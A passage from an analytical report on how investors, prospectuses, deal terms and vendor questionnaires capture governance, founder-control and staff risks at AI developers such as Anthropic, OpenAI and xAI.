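| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but 49.9% in total on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
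| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Selling more shares to the public won't change this, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many other shares exist.

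The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their vote. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the deciding vote.

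If Gompers and colleagues are right that a small financial stake matters more than extra votes, the pledge makes the structure riskier for shareholders, because founders with fewer shares lose less when the share price falls. But each founder would keep shares worth about $4 billion, so they would still care about the price.

Investors are used to founder control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share. Technology companies that have listed with multiple share classes since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Causation could run the other way, as Cremers and colleagues accept for their own results.

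The disclosures didn't deter buyers either. On 17 November Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and a day later it priced 980 million at $83. Even so, buyers might have paid more for a company they could influence.

### Who appoints directors and who can overrule the trust

The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The general shareholder vote fills the other three, and Zinner explains that the founders therefore choose those directors alone.

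A vacancy can weaken the trust's majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the arrangements before the listing, reports that the trust had filled only three of its four seats. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. Investors holding preferred shares also elected a director at that time. After the listing, the founders' vote decides every seat that the trust does not.

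Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a founder and the chief executive's sister. The notice gives her time to object but no veto. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprinted Reuters report.

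The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. To force a delay, they would have to elect directors willing to overrule the managers, and it isn't clear that managers must bring such a decision to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he knew of no explicit requirement to do so. Shareholders who fear that trustees will put safety ahead of profit may therefore overestimate how quickly the trustees could act.

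The power to overrule the trust appears to have moved from investors to the founders. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can now overrule it if employees support them.

That would make Anthropic's employees the deciding group in a serious dispute. If the directors chosen by the trust blocked a release that the founders wanted, the founders' 50.1% vote would not be enough to replace them, so the outcome could depend on how the staff voted their Class E shares. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in November 2023, and their power came from being ready to leave for Microsoft. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees would lose their votes by going to a competitor. A mass departure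 to a rival would still hurt the company, but those who left would have no say in any vote about the trust.

### What happens when founders leave

Wise points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a deadlock between founders would leave the decision to ordinary shareholders. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

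The Class F share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five must leave. If each had a 7% chance of leaving every year, about the rate Aran, Broughman and Pollman found for chief executives, the chance that at least five had left would be about 3% after five years and 25% after ten. This assumes that the founders decide independently and that anyone who leaves Anthropic also leaves the founders' company. Several could leave at once after a quarrel, which would make an early end more likely.

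Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the founders elect now. The trust would keep its majority, so outside shareholders would gain influence but not control. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. If the trust's power had also ended, a hostile buyer would need two annual meetings to win a majority of the seven seats. Most large US companies have abandoned staggered boards because they make directors slower to respond to shareholders.

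### Warnings about Anthropic's people

Nolan reports that risk factors take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing, and lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the five that stand out. This extends key-person risk beyond a leader's departure, since a leader who stays can also lose the company business. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Such candour may lead some customers to trust Anthropic more and others to question buying from it.

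Anthropic also tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. This is an unusual admission for a share offering, and employees who share the concern have a strong reason to oppose a release. But investors can't tell from that phrase how many employees are worried or what they might do, and Axios reported the staff's fears about unreleased models only six days after the filing took effect.

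Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan thinks it may contain the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company preparing to list. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. In November, though, Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back. If it would do so without the rest of the industry, the filing gave shareholders too little warning of delays.

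Mowshowitz titles the staff section of his commentary "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", a version of the slogan that OpenAI's employees posted when they demanded Sam Altman's return. But Anthropic's dependence on its staff may be changing, because it says in the filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. This could make individual engineers easier to replace and the few people who can still check the models' work harder to replace. Anthropic warns that it may lose visibility into its own operations.

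Some of the most useful information about hiring and retention is in the contracts attached to the filing, which include employee share plans and severance terms. Shareholders can use them to work out what an executive would gain or lose by leaving, which they cannot learn from a general warning about competition for talent.

Prospectuses often also state whether a union represents the company's employees and whether managers consider labour relations good. Because these statements cover only the company's own employees, they would not have alerted investors to the dispute involving a contractor's security guards that sent Anthropic's San Francisco staff home for two days.

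### SpaceX and its dependence on Elon Musk

SpaceX's prospectus covers xAI, its AI developer, along with rockets and satellites. The prospectus warns that SpaceX is "highly dependent" on Musk, who does not work there full time. This warning is more specific than most because it names the person and describes an existing problem, but it includes no estimate of what Musk's divided attention costs the company.

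Musk's power is also more personal than that of Anthropic's founders. No one at SpaceX can outvote Musk, whereas Dario Amodei needs three other founders to cast the Class F vote and cannot choose most of the board. On the other hand, Musk has far more to lose from a fall in the share price:

| Who holds control | Power over the board | Share of the company's equity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |
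| Anthropic's founders | Elect three of seven directors | Roughly 10%, or 2% after their pledged gifts |
| Musk at SpaceX | 85.1% of shareholders' votes | About 42% |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Appoints and removes every director | 26% |

The materiality test makes it easier for SpaceX to leave problems at xAI out of its prospectus. SpaceX listed at $1.77 trillion, so its lawyers can reasonably ask whether the loss of several xAI researchers matters to the company as a whole. At an independent developer, the same departures could threaten the whole business and would be hard to omit. SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had not discussed whether departures from xAI reduced the value of its assets, and that complaint is partly a dispute about this test. Alphabet's shareholders face the same difficulty with Google DeepMind.

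### OpenAI's nonprofit and its unpublished prospectus

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through Class N shares. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

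On paper, this is a more direct threat to revenue than Anthropic's trust, whose trustees can act only through the directors they elect. In practice, Altman or a substitute first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, doubts that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the prospect of large profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces that conflict.

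Investors cannot tell from a statement of legal powers who would win a dispute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it had the legal right to do, but employees and investors forced it to reverse the decision within five days.

OpenAI has no public prospectus in which shareholders could check these points, and any draft it has submitted remains private. US companies can submit a draft to the regulator privately if they publish it at least 15 days before marketing the shares. Anthropic announced its private submission on 1 June and published almost five months later. Axios expected OpenAI to have published its filing by the time Anthropic priced its shares, but in September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI.

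EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit organisations, wrote to the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking it to make OpenAI disclose all its governance risks and their potential financial consequences for investors, according to 中财网. The request about financial consequences is more ambitious, because it could push OpenAI to measure risks rather than only mention them. The site also reported in July that the SEC was inclined to relax disclosure requirements for highly valued companies.

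中财网 warns that nobody independently valued the nonprofit's interest when OpenAI restructured, and that a court might order the company to give the nonprofit more equity. If a court transferred another 5% of the company to the nonprofit, the other owners' combined share would fall from 74% to 69%. They would lose about 6.8% of their holdings, or $43 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

OpenAI's governance structure may also change if investors dislike it. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI could not list at a reasonable valuation and therefore asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement. Investors who expected such a change would demand a smaller discount for the nonprofit's control, so a high price at listing would not prove that they were comfortable with that control.

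### What the large shareholders report

Shareholders in Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also bear some of these risks. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% after Anthropic's listing, before counting the extra shares sold by the underwriters. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, a 10% fall caused by a dispute over control would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $22 billion and Alphabet's by about $20 billion.

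The three companies have accounted for their stakes in different ways. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 because it revalued its stake in Anthropic at a higher price. Microsoft recorded a share of OpenAI's losses, which cut its net income by $3.1 billion in the same quarter. Alphabet reported a gain of about $8 billion in early 2025 on a stake in a private company it did not name.

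A leadership crisis at Anthropic could therefore affect Amazon's accounts sooner than one at OpenAI would affect Microsoft's. If Anthropic's share price fell, Amazon's profit could fall in the next quarter. Microsoft's accounts might show little until the crisis increased OpenAI's losses or Microsoft decided that its investment had lost value. Neither company's figures would separate the cost of the crisis from the effects of slow sales or a weak stock market, so shareholders can see from these disclosures how much they have at stake, but not how much governance risk costs them.

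### Boilerplate and legal liability

Mowshowitz calls prospectuses mostly "repetitious boilerplate" but says some parts still matter. A simple way to find those parts is to look for sentences a competitor could not print. A warning about depending on skilled staff fails this test because almost any company could make it. One that passes is Anthropic's statement that its founders' vote ends when fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days.

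Even the routine passages have some value, because a company can owe heavy damages for leaving something out. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks selling the shares have their own reason to ask about quarrels among a company's leaders.

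If Anthropic had concealed a serious dispute between its founders and trustees, and its shares fell from $83 to $60 when the news came out, buyers could claim up to $23 a share. Anthropic (2026) reported when the offering closed that it came to 1.127 billion shares, so the maximum claim would be about $26 billion. The company could reduce that by proving that other news had caused part of the fall.

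Vague warnings don't always protect a company. In 2023 a US appeals court let investors continue a lawsuit against Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had. A developer that warned of possible disagreements among its founders after two of them had threatened to resign could face a similar claim.

This protection weakens with time. Section 11 liability depends on whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November 2026. Investors suing over later reports usually rely on a general anti-fraud rule that requires proof of intent or recklessness. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that one part of this rule covers an omission only if it makes another statement misleading. A shareholder who buys in 2028 may therefore have a weaker claim over an undisclosed boardroom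 dispute than someone who bought at the listing.

Liability also helps to explain why prospectuses are so long and contain so few estimates. Lawyers have good reason to mention every risk, because an extra warning costs a company almost nothing and may defeat a lawsuit. They also have good reason to leave out estimates, which could help plaintiffs. If a developer put the yearly chance of losing its chief executive at 4% and the executive left a month later, investors would ask what the board had known.

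This problem affects the attached contracts less, because they set out rights and obligations that already exist. Anthropic's filing made its trust agreement public, whereas in early October loops could only guess at how shareholders might dissolve the trust. But a company can black out terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets that govern some of Google's funding, so its shareholders know that this funding depends on revenue but not what the targets are.

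## What investors ask and negotiate before investing

Investors in a private developer can ask about matters that lawyers would keep out of a prospectus, and they can refuse to pay until they are satisfied. The answers are usually confidential, but many US deals start from the same published forms, so outsiders can see what investors normally ask about founders and staff.

### Questions for a fund and questions for a company

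A pension fund often buys into private companies through a venture capital fund. The pension fund questions the venture fund's managers, and those managers question the developer.

The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents investors in private funds, publishes a questionnaire that a pension fund can send to a private fund's managers before investing. It covers the ownership of the managers' firm, departures from their team, succession and lawsuits. In these documents, a "key person" is a manager whom investors trust to choose companies. If named managers leave, fund contracts often require the fund to stop making new investments until its investors agree to continue.

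Suppose a pension fund invests in an investment fund that has put 40% of its money into Anthropic. The key-person clause protects the pension fund if the investment fund's two senior partners leave, but not if Dario Amodei leaves Anthropic, although that loss could be much larger. The pension fund could therefore get good answers to every key-person question without learning anything about the people who run Anthropic.

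Responsible-AI questionnaires cover the companies themselves, but mainly how they manage AI. A 2024 framework from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity covers topics such as the board's responsibility for AI, staff awareness and the handling of AI incidents. Good answers on these topics don't rule out a sudden change of leadership. OpenAI could have given good answers a few hours before its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023.

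### What the standard contracts ask

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US industry group, publishes model contracts for investments in start-ups. In the purchase agreement, the company makes statements about itself, including that none of its executives plans to leave, and must list any exceptions in a schedule. Investors can then ask about those exceptions.

NVCA has since narrowed who that statement covers. Its *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2020) applied the statement to "key employees", including anyone who "develops, invents, programs or designs" the company's intellectual property. By 2023, it applied only to officers. At an AI developer, the older wording would cover the researchers who designed a training method, but the newer wording would cover them only if they were also officers. Investors who think of this can still add names.

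The statement also covers only what the company knows, which the 2020 agreement defines as the knowledge of certain named officers. A researcher's private talks with a competitor wouldn't make the statement false if none of those officers had heard about them. The statement describes intentions only on the day it is made. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence less than three months after investors valued it at $32 billion. A statement about officers' plans would have helped those investors only if Gross had already meant to leave when the company made it.

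In an optional paragraph on staff action, the company states that no union has sought to represent its employees, that it knows of no union organising, and that no strike that could seriously harm the business is pending or, as far as it knows, threatened. A developer in Google DeepMind's position would have to disclose its union campaign. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a petition against a military contract, though such a petition might affect customers more.

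The employee section has no question about who would replace the chief executive. The closest provision is an optional term in NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) that requires the company to adopt, within 90 days after the investment, policies on hiring executives and finding independent directors.

Banks that sell shares to the public sometimes also ask the company to state that it knows of no "key employee or significant group of employees" planning to leave. Law Insider's *Common use of Employment Matters Clause in Contracts* lists 38 contracts with such a clause. The wording would cover an event like the staff letter at OpenAI in November 2023. The clause also covers labour disputes at major contractors if they could seriously harm the company, a test that the two days of remote work at Anthropic would probably not have met.

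### How deal terms price the risk

Founder vesting makes leaving expensive. Under the customary schedule, founders and employees earn their shares over four years and get none if they leave in the first year. For example, a founder who is due to own 8% of a company and leaves after two and a half years keeps 5% and gives up 3%, which makes every other shareholder's stake about 3.1% larger. If the departure cuts the company's value by 3%, the other shareholders roughly break even.

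Vesting protects investors for only four years unless the company grants new shares, and a competitor can pay a departing founder for whatever they give up. Competition for staff has weakened this protection further. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped the waiting period before new employees' shares start to vest. Investors can also ask for agreements not to join a competitor, but these are generally unenforceable against employees in California, where many AI developers are based.

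Investors can negotiate a veto over some company decisions. According to Nixon Peabody's *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement*, such agreements commonly list actions that need the consent of directors chosen by the investors. If the list includes dismissing the chief executive, the rest of the board can't do so without that consent. But the veto can't stop a chief executive from resigning, and it can keep a bad one in the job.

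Investors' information rights are limited. NVCA's model agreement gives large investors annual and quarterly accounts, the approved budget and a count of the company's shares. They can visit the company and question its officers, but it may withhold confidential information. The agreement doesn't require the company to report how many researchers have left. Investors also give up their legal right to inspect the company's records until it lists its shares.

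Some investors can send an observer to board meetings. The observer receives whatever the company gives the directors but must leave when the board discusses matters such as legal advice or trade secrets. An observer might not have seen Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman, because Sutskever sent it only to the outside directors. All these rights normally end when the company goes public, so people who buy shares on the stock exchange don't get them.

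Key-person insurance is the most direct way to price the loss of a leader, because an insurer quotes a premium for it. The NVCA model includes it as optional life insurance that pays the company, with a note that it doesn't suit every business. Life insurance pays nothing if a researcher joins a competitor or the board dismisses the founder. The payouts are also small for a frontier developer. If a chief executive's death cut Anthropic's June valuation by 10%, a $100 million policy would cover about 0.1% of the loss.

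Directors' and officers' insurance is more common in these deals. It pays legal costs and damages when someone sues a company's leaders over their decisions. Insurers can charge more if they think a board is likely to be sued, so the premium partly reflects governance risk, but companies rarely publish what they pay. Many policies also exclude lawsuits between insured people, so a lawsuit between founders and directors could be left uncovered.

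Investors can also pay in stages, with some of the money up front and the rest on a set date or when the company meets a condition. NVCA (2025) added wording for this to its model documents in October 2025. The largest known staged investment in an AI developer dates from more than six months earlier.

### SoftBank's conditional $20 billion

On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's investors then held claims on its profits, many of them capped, instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI planned to replace those claims with shares in a new company.

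SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) made half of the $40 billion depend on that change. OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 "in certain circumstances":

| | Restructured in time | Not restructured in time |
|---|---|---|
| First payment, April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second payment, December 2025 | Up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion |
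| OpenAI's value before the new money | $260 billion | $260 billion |

SoftBank planned for other investors to provide up to $10 billion of the investment. Its fund paid $7.5 billion of the first $10 billion, according to SoftBank's *Annual Report* (2025). Without a restructuring, SoftBank would still have owed the second $10 billion, so it would have invested a total of $17.5 billion instead of $30 billion.

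OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, five days before the main deadline, and other investors contributed $11 billion, as SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reported. These payments brought the total investment to $41 billion.

The condition changed how much SoftBank would invest, but not the price. The full $40 billion investment valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and by December a sale of existing shares had valued it at $500 billion (SiliconANGLE (2025)). At the later valuation, the stake SoftBank bought with its last $22.5 billion was worth about $37.5 billion, ignoring any new shares issued in between.

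SoftBank's investment would also convert into preferred shares that entitled it to get its money back in a sale before ordinary shareholders received anything. This term protects an investor against any large fall in value, whether the cause is a boardroom fight or weak revenue, so it is weak evidence of how SoftBank viewed governance risk in particular.

SoftBank's condition was more specific, but it covered only one part of OpenAI's governance risk, who would receive the profits. The nonprofit kept control of the board after the restructuring, and SoftBank announced no condition requiring Altman or any researcher to stay.

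In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). The special condition was gone now that the restructuring was finished, as one would expect if SoftBank had wanted it because of that particular risk. SoftBank would still pay in three instalments of $10 billion on set dates. It borrowed the July payment on the day it invested it (SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026)). The dates may have suited SoftBank's own financing, so payment in stages alone isn't evidence that an investor is worried.

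### What the condition reveals about SoftBank's view

The SoftBank condition burdened OpenAI in a way that a prospectus warning does not, because OpenAI had to plan its spending for almost seven months without knowing whether it would receive $20 billion. SoftBank presumably gave something up too, since it could have used the same bargaining power to ask for a lower price. The two companies had little reason to negotiate the condition if both thought the risk was trivial.

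But the condition doesn't reveal how likely SoftBank thought it was that the restructuring would fail. Let *p* be the chance of failure, and *v* the value of each dollar invested if it failed. The expected saving from holding back $20 billion is:

saving = p × (1 − v) × $20 billion

If SoftBank saw a 5% chance of failure and thought each dollar invested would then be worth 20 cents, the condition saved it $800 million on average. The average saving would be the same if SoftBank saw a 40% chance of failure and thought each dollar would then be worth 90 cents. An investor with either view would want the condition, so outsiders can't tell from the contract which view SoftBank held.

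The contract gives some indication of *v*. SoftBank promised to pay a second $10 billion at the same price even if the restructuring failed, which it probably would not have done if it expected an unrestructured OpenAI to be nearly worthless. Mondaq's *Milestone Money* describes partial payments and extra time as ordinary fallbacks in staged deals. SoftBank's contract had both, so the promise may also have been a compromise.

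The condition could have changed *p* as well. OpenAI's managers could cite its deadline and the $20 billion at stake when negotiating with the nonprofit, Microsoft and the state attorneys general, who all had a say in the restructuring. SoftBank may have thought this pressure would turn a quite likely failure into an unlikely one.

### Investors who accepted little control

Other investors have accepted far less protection when putting billions of dollars into developers. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, and Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes. Investors gave Thinking Machines Lab $2 billion, even though Mira Murati's vote on its board outweighed those of all the other directors combined, according to news reports in 2025.

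At OpenAI, these investors negotiated over control when they had the power to ask for more, which suggests they didn't think the risk was small. Microsoft obtained an observer seat after the November 2023 crisis, when OpenAI badly needed its support. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if the company failed to restructure within two years. SoftBank won its condition when it was offering more money than almost any other investor could.

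The other explanation is that too many investors were competing for the shares. The standard forms are negotiable, and the law firm Gesmer Updegrove says most of the bargaining is over the term sheet, the short outline the two sides agree on before lawyers draft the contracts. A founder with five offers can reject the one that asks for a veto. Cremers and colleagues suspected that sought-after founders at listed companies had the same advantage.

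SoftBank reported that demand from its co-investors exceeded the amount on offer. This is weak evidence of competition, because the co-investors were buying at the March price when others were paying about two thirds more. Almost anyone would want shares on those terms, even if they were worried about OpenAI's governance.

For OpenAI, bargaining power explains the pattern better, since investors asked for more protection when they could. Founder-controlled start-ups are harder to judge. Murati's investors could have thought the risk enormous and still not asked for votes. They were paying largely for Murati, so using votes to dismiss her would have destroyed much of what they had bought.

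Large technology companies have another reason to accept little control, because competition regulators look more closely at an investor that can influence a rival. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while regulators were examining the relationship between the two companies.

A better test would follow one founder through good and bad markets. Suppose Thinking Machines had to raise money when few investors were interested. If the new investors obtained real votes on the board, then earlier investors probably went without them because they were competing for shares. If the new investors still didn't ask for votes, that would suggest investors see little use in controlling a company that depends so heavily on its founder.

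## What vendor questionnaires and audit reports ask

Few customers have the bargaining power that SoftBank had with OpenAI. Before a large organisation buys an AI service, its risk team usually sends the supplier a standard questionnaire and reads the supplier's audit reports. The best-known questionnaires together contain several thousand questions, mostly about security, data protection and keeping systems running. Only a handful concern the supplier's owners, leaders or staff relations.

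### The main questionnaires

Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for supplier-risk managers, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG). The organisation's *Coming Soon* gave 19 September 2025 as the release date of the 2026 edition. A licence costs a company $7,000 a year, according to the organisation's *SIG EV Questionnaire*. The names of SIG's 21 subject areas and the list of laws and standards it maps to are public, but the questions are not. State of AI, a consultant's website, counts 1,936 questions in the longest version and 128 in the shortest.

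The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, offers two free questionnaires. The older one, the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), covers cloud services. Its fourth version has 261 yes-or-no questions, according to Copla's *CAIQ (Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire)*. The newer one, the AI-CAIQ, covers AI systems, and its current version is dated 23 June 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, 2026). It has 320 questions about 247 controls, or safeguards a company should have in place, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026).

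Universities have their own questionnaire, the HECVAT, which they and their suppliers can use for free. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* lists version 4.1.6 as current. SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?* counts 321 questions in the questionnaire and dates the first release of HECVAT 4 to 10 February 2025.

CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, publishes the *Vendor Supply Chain Risk Management (SCRM) Template* (2021), a set of questions that any buyer of information technology can use. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has a draft catalogue called the *System of Trust Body of Knowledge* (30 July 2026). Buyers choose from its 2,144 measures, most of which are worded so that "yes" is a bad sign.

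The table compares all six on the risks in this report. "Yes" means a question covers the item itself, and "partly" means a question covers something close to it.

| Item | SIG 2026 | CAIQ 4.0.2 | AI-CAIQ 1.1 | HECVAT 4.1 | US agency template, April 2021 | System of Trust 1.5 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Not public | None found | None found | Yes | No | Yes |
| Board disputes | Not public | None found | None found | None found | No | Partly |
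| Named key people and succession | Not public | None found | None found | None found | Partly | Partly |
| Staff turnover | Not public | None found | None found | None found | Partly | Yes |
| Labour disputes | Not public | None found | None found | None found | No | Partly |
| Staff able to alter or stop the service | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

SIG may cover more than its public material shows. Its subject areas include operational resilience and "Environmental, Social, Governance", and either could contain questions about succession or labour relations. Mitratech, which licenses the questionnaire, reports in *SIG 2026* that there are new questions on whether a supplier can sustain critical operations during a disruption. An anonymous GitHub user, opexxx (2022), reposted an older edition in *Shared Assessments Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire*.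 Its questions about the board concern whether the board funds information security properly and checks that the security programme works.

### Owners and leaders

HECVAT includes a question about a supplier's ownership and structure. HECVAT Pro's *Company Ownership and Structure*, from a website that sells guidance on the form, says buyers want to spot sudden changes of owner, foreign influence and financial weakness. It warns that "private investors" is too vague an answer. The question has a weight of 5 out of 10, but EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* describes a feature that lets a university mark items as "non-negotiable", which could make a satisfactory answer a condition of purchase.

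Even a full answer might mislead a customer of Anthropic. A list of shareholders would show large stakes for Amazon and Google, whose shares carry almost no votes. The trust that elects most of the board has no claim on profits and could easily be missing from the list. The customer would need to ask who elects the directors and who can overrule them.

Buyers who use MITRE's System of Trust would mostly ask about a supplier's foreign owners and whether they can identify its owners. MITRE also counts a competitor's influence over a supplier as a risk. That would apply to Anthropic, because Google owns more than a tenth of the company and sells rival models.

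The catalogue's heading "Susceptibility due to Personnel" covers the chance that hostile outsiders will target a supplier through its employees, not the supplier's dependence on key people. The buyer checks whether key managers or engineers have gone bankrupt or have heavy debts, whether they are or were citizens of a "country of concern", and how many visas the supplier sponsors for people from such countries. These checks don't cover whether someone plans to leave, so a chief scientist who is about to resign could pass. A loyal researcher who was once a Chinese citizen would fail if the buyer counts China as a country of concern.

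Checks on employees' debts and foreign ties help identify people whom a hostile government could pressure. They were designed to counter espionage, so they don't show a buyer which employees the developer depends on.

Other measures in the catalogue are closer to leadership risk but crude. One is whether three or more negative reports about a company's leaders have appeared in the press or on social media. Any well-known developer would exceed that in an ordinary week, so the count can't show whether its board is divided. The catalogue also defines lack of experience as a risk that covers key managers and engineers, but it measures this only by the company's age. On that basis OpenAI, founded in 2015, looks more experienced than Anthropic, founded in 2021, even though Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

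### Losing staff

CISA asks whether the supplier has a continuity plan for "disruptions and significant loss of staff". This question best fits OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when about nine in ten employees threatened to leave. Few companies could truthfully claim to have a plan for losing that large a share of their staff.

The agency published the template during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the follow-up question, which concerns illness, is whether employees are "cross-trained and able to perform multiple duties". Cross-training works well when a tenth of the staff are ill for two weeks, but it helps much less when a whole team leaves for a competitor, because the people who could have covered for one another have all left.

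Two other questions in the template are more useful than they look. The first is whether departing employees pass on their knowledge, which matters when they are researchers who remember why past experiments failed. The second is "Can personnel work remotely?", which Anthropic's staff evidently could during the security guards' dispute.

The first of MITRE's two proposed measures of turnover is whether a company has both above-average turnover for its industry and negative reviews from employees. A developer whose researchers left happily to found rivals would not meet the second condition, although it would lose as much knowledge as if they had left unhappy.

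The second measure is how much the turnover rate has varied over five years or less, with a "normalized deviation" of 25% or more treated as the worst result. If this means the standard deviation of staff turnover divided by its average, the result can be perverse. A developer that lost 8%, 10%, 12%, 10% and 20% of its staff in successive years would score 35%, which counts as the worst result, while one that lost 30% every year would score zero.

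Labour disputes get the least attention. The closest measure in the System of Trust covers a supplier's difficulty in recruiting or keeping skilled workers, and the System also has a long section on forced labour. A buyer of Google's Gemini could work through the US agency's whole template without learning that DeepMind staff had applied for union recognition.

### Staff who could alter or stop the service

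Employee misuse of access is the only item that all six documents cover to some extent, because security teams have long worried about it. The older SIG edition that opexxx reposted asks whether developers can access the live system. CISA asks how a supplier prevents unauthorised changes to its code.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its code review. It promised additional checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review.

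Requiring two people to approve each change is a common safeguard, but it makes a supplier more vulnerable to collective action. Suppose four engineers can approve changes to a live model, and every change needs two of them. If each is away one day in ten, independently of the others, fewer than two will be available on about 0.4% of days. If all four join the same strike, nobody can approve an urgent repair. A customer worried about both absences and strikes should ask how many people can approve changes and whether they all belong to the same team.

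### How much a "yes" reveals

Suppliers answer yes to nearly every question. In the completed CAIQ it published, Google Cloud (2023) answered yes to 36 of the 37 questions on audits, application security and business continuity. The exception was a question about whether it includes local emergency authorities in its disaster exercises.

Google's answers may all be correct, but a customer learns little from a question that almost every supplier answers the same way. Suppose 98% of well-run suppliers and 95% of badly run ones would answer yes to a question. If the customer thinks there is an 80% chance that a supplier is well run, a yes raises that only to 80.5%.

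A yes can also mean that a supplier almost meets a requirement. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public register called STAR, where suppliers post their questionnaires and certificates. In its AI programme, suppliers may answer yes despite minor gaps if they document the gaps and set a date for fixing them, according to the alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. This is reasonable for a programme meant to help companies improve, but customers should read the notes as well as the answers.

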